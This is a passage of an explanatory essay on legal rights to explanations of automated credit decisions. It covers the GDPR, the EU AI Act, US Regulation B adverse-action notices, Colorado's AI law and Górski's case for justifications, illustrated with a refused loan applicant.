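The GDPR could also change under amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One would let companies refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. A company might try to use this against an applicant who wants evidence for a lawsuit, though she could answer that the CJEU thinks the information is meant for challenging decisions. Agreement on the remaining parts of the package is expected in the first half of 2027, according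 to the consultancy usd's page *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

### From an explanation to a challenge

People who want an automated decision changed need rights beyond an explanation. Under the GDPR, people subject to a permitted automated decision, such as one needed for a contract, can usually give their view, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. The Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers similar rights. Article 86 of the AI Act gives a right to an explanation but not to a review, so anyone who wants the decision changed has to rely on another law.

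The information the woman needs depends on her complaint. If the phone company recorded the missed bill by mistake, she needs to see the entry, and she can then demand a correction under the GDPR without knowing how much the entry lowered her score. If she believes the bank miscounted her points, she needs the points table. If she suspects that the bank treats women worse than men, she needs other people's results or a test of the model.

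The review can also be a formality. A loan officer looking at the same 570 points and the same pass mark will probably reach the same result. He could reach a different one if he had the power to depart from the score and had information that the model lacked, for example that the woman had been disputing the phone bill for months. The right to give her own view matters most in cases like this.

### The American list of reasons

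In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them they can request those reasons. Congress added this duty in 1976, partly to discourage discrimination and partly so that people could correct mistakes and learn where their credit was weak. Regulation B, a federal rule, requires lenders to give the "principal" reasons and doesn't allow them to say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

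Regulation B comes with a sample form on which the lender can tick reasons from a list. With phrases from the form, the woman's notice might read:

> We are unable to offer you credit. Our principal reasons are:
>
> - Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others
> - Limited credit experience
> - Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report

She gets this without having to prove that a computer made the decision. If the lender used a credit report, another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, entitles her to a free copy and lets her dispute errors. The report would show her the phone bill, which the notice doesn't name.

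But the notice doesn't tell her how many points she lost for each reason, what the pass mark was or what would have been enough. The official commentary on Regulation B states that lenders needn't explain how or why a factor counted against someone. A lender may write "length of residence", for example, without adding that the applicant had lived at her address for too short a time. She can guess this if the lender used an ordinary scorecard, but might guess wrong if it used a forest of decision trees.

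The commentary also lets lenders choose how to pick the principal reasons. They can compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the averages at the woman's bank were as follows.

| Factor | Her points | Average of people who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 150 | 200 | 170 |
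| Age of oldest account | 90 | 115 | 140 |
| Recent applications | 110 | 125 | 135 |
| Debts | 220 | 165 | 150 |

Compared with people who just passed, she is furthest behind on her payment record, by 50 points, and then on the age of her account. Compared with all applicants, she is furthest behind on the age of her account, also by 50 points, and her payment record comes third. With only four factors, the bank would presumably list all three weak ones. But the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, so a lender whose model has a hundred inputs must leave most of them out. Its choice of comparison could then determine whether she learns about the phone bill, even though removing that bill would have raised her score more than any other single change.

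The form can mislead if lenders treat it as complete. In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, took the position that using a complicated model doesn't excuse a lender from giving specific reasons. If the real reason isn't on the form, the lender has to write it in. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague a reason. Because the circulars only interpret the law, lenders would still have to give reasons if the bureau withdrew its guidance.

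In November 2025 the bureau proposed to narrow other parts of Regulation B by removing liability for practices that harm a protected group without intent to discriminate. The proposal would not change the statement of reasons, but it would make some reasons less useful. An applicant might learn that a factor counted against her and show that it mostly hurts people of her ethnic background, but no longer have a claim under the rule.

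Colorado tried to go further with a 2024 law covering jobs, housing, insurance and health care as well as loans. As passed, it required organisations to tell people the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision, how an AI system had contributed, and what kind of data the system had used and where the data came from. People could also correct wrong data and appeal to a human reviewer where technically feasible. In August 2025 lawmakers postponed the start from February to June 2026 to give themselves time to reconsider the law. The law is therefore better evidence of what a legislature might require than of how well such requirements work.

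### Explanation or justification

Górski argues that lawmakers and lenders have paid too much attention to technical explanations. Tools such as LIME and SHAP were built for developers, and in the studies he cites, including his own, lawyers found that the output did not fit the way they work. He calls it a "regulatory fiction" when a lender appears to comply with the law by sending an applicant a list of weights that leaves her no better able to respond.

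Górski proposes that lenders justify their decisions rather than explain how they reached them. Philosophers distinguish how someone arrives at a conclusion from the reasons that support it. We expect a judge to give facts, legal rules and an argument that connects them, but not to describe her brain activity or every thought she had along the way. A judge who relies on an expert can't simply write that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit bureau should have to meet a similar standard.

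To justify its decision to the woman, the bank might say that three credit applications in a short time often mean that someone urgently needs money, so it treats them as a sign of risk. She could then reply that she had only been comparing prices for the same loan, or point to the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about a person's finances. A letter saying only that recent applications lowered her score by 50 points would not suggest either reply.

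The best reply to Górski is that a justification can be good without giving the real reason for the decision. The letter about the woman's debts could be legally sound even if her debts played no part in the refusal, and she would then be contesting the wrong reason. If the model penalised her on unlawful grounds, a well-written justification would also make this harder to discover.

The comparison with judges is also weaker than it looks. We accept a judge's written reasons partly because nobody can rerun her deliberations with one fact changed. A bank can rerun its model that way, often in less than a second. It would be odd to accept only written reasons from a bank when much better evidence is available. The CJEU's ruling in CK's case, which Górski doesn't discuss, also supports this view, because it requires the company to explain the principles it actually applied.

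Górski's position is more moderate than his title suggests. He accepts that technical tools can uncover how a model works, as long as a person turns the results into something the applicant can use. He also considers having language models write the justifications, with logical rules to keep them consistent with expert knowledge. Such rules could detect a letter that contradicts the bank's policy, but detecting a false reason would also require someone to check the letter against the model's behaviour.

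The two demands are therefore compatible. The lender should first establish what affected the score and then explain why that factor is a fair ground for refusing credit. The American notice lacks the second step, and the CJEU's press release doesn't clearly require it. Górski points out that under European data protection guidelines, companies should already explain why they consider the data relevant, so lenders have some legal basis for including it.

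### When the firm that owes the explanation doesn't have it

The company that must explain a decision often did not build the model. Article 86 of the AI Act places the duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank or an employer. The Consumer Credit Directive places it on the lender. The developer or the credit bureau may hold the records, and its contract with the lender may limit what it has to share.

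The woman could therefore receive two partial explanations. Her bank can tell her that she scored 570 and needed 600, but not how the bureau arrived at 570. The bureau can list her points, but it may not know the bank's pass mark or whether the bank considered anything else. Even if both answers are correct, she would have to put them together herself.

Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could supply the explanation cards with the system, under the AI Act's rules on instructions for deployers, so that a bank could build its own explanation from them. But those rules don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027, and the method for producing the cards doesn't yet work for the most complicated models. Until then, a lender can protect itself by buying a scoring system only if the contract guarantees the records it needs.

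*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026 by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, addresses the same imbalance. It concludes that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to find problems. The committee also heard that people often don't know that an AI system has affected them, in which case they won't think to ask for an explanation. It called for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator, and wants whoever can best prevent a harm to be responsible for it.

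### What a chatbot user is owed

None of these rights helps the man who asked about ibuprofen. Nobody made a decision about him, so he has no decision to contest or demand reasons for. If he wrote about his health, the GDPR entitles him to know which personal data the company holds on him, but not why the model advised against regular use.

The AI Act does require developers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that this duty began to apply on 2 August 2026, a date the July amendments did not change. The man therefore learns that he is talking to an AI system, but not whether its advice is right.
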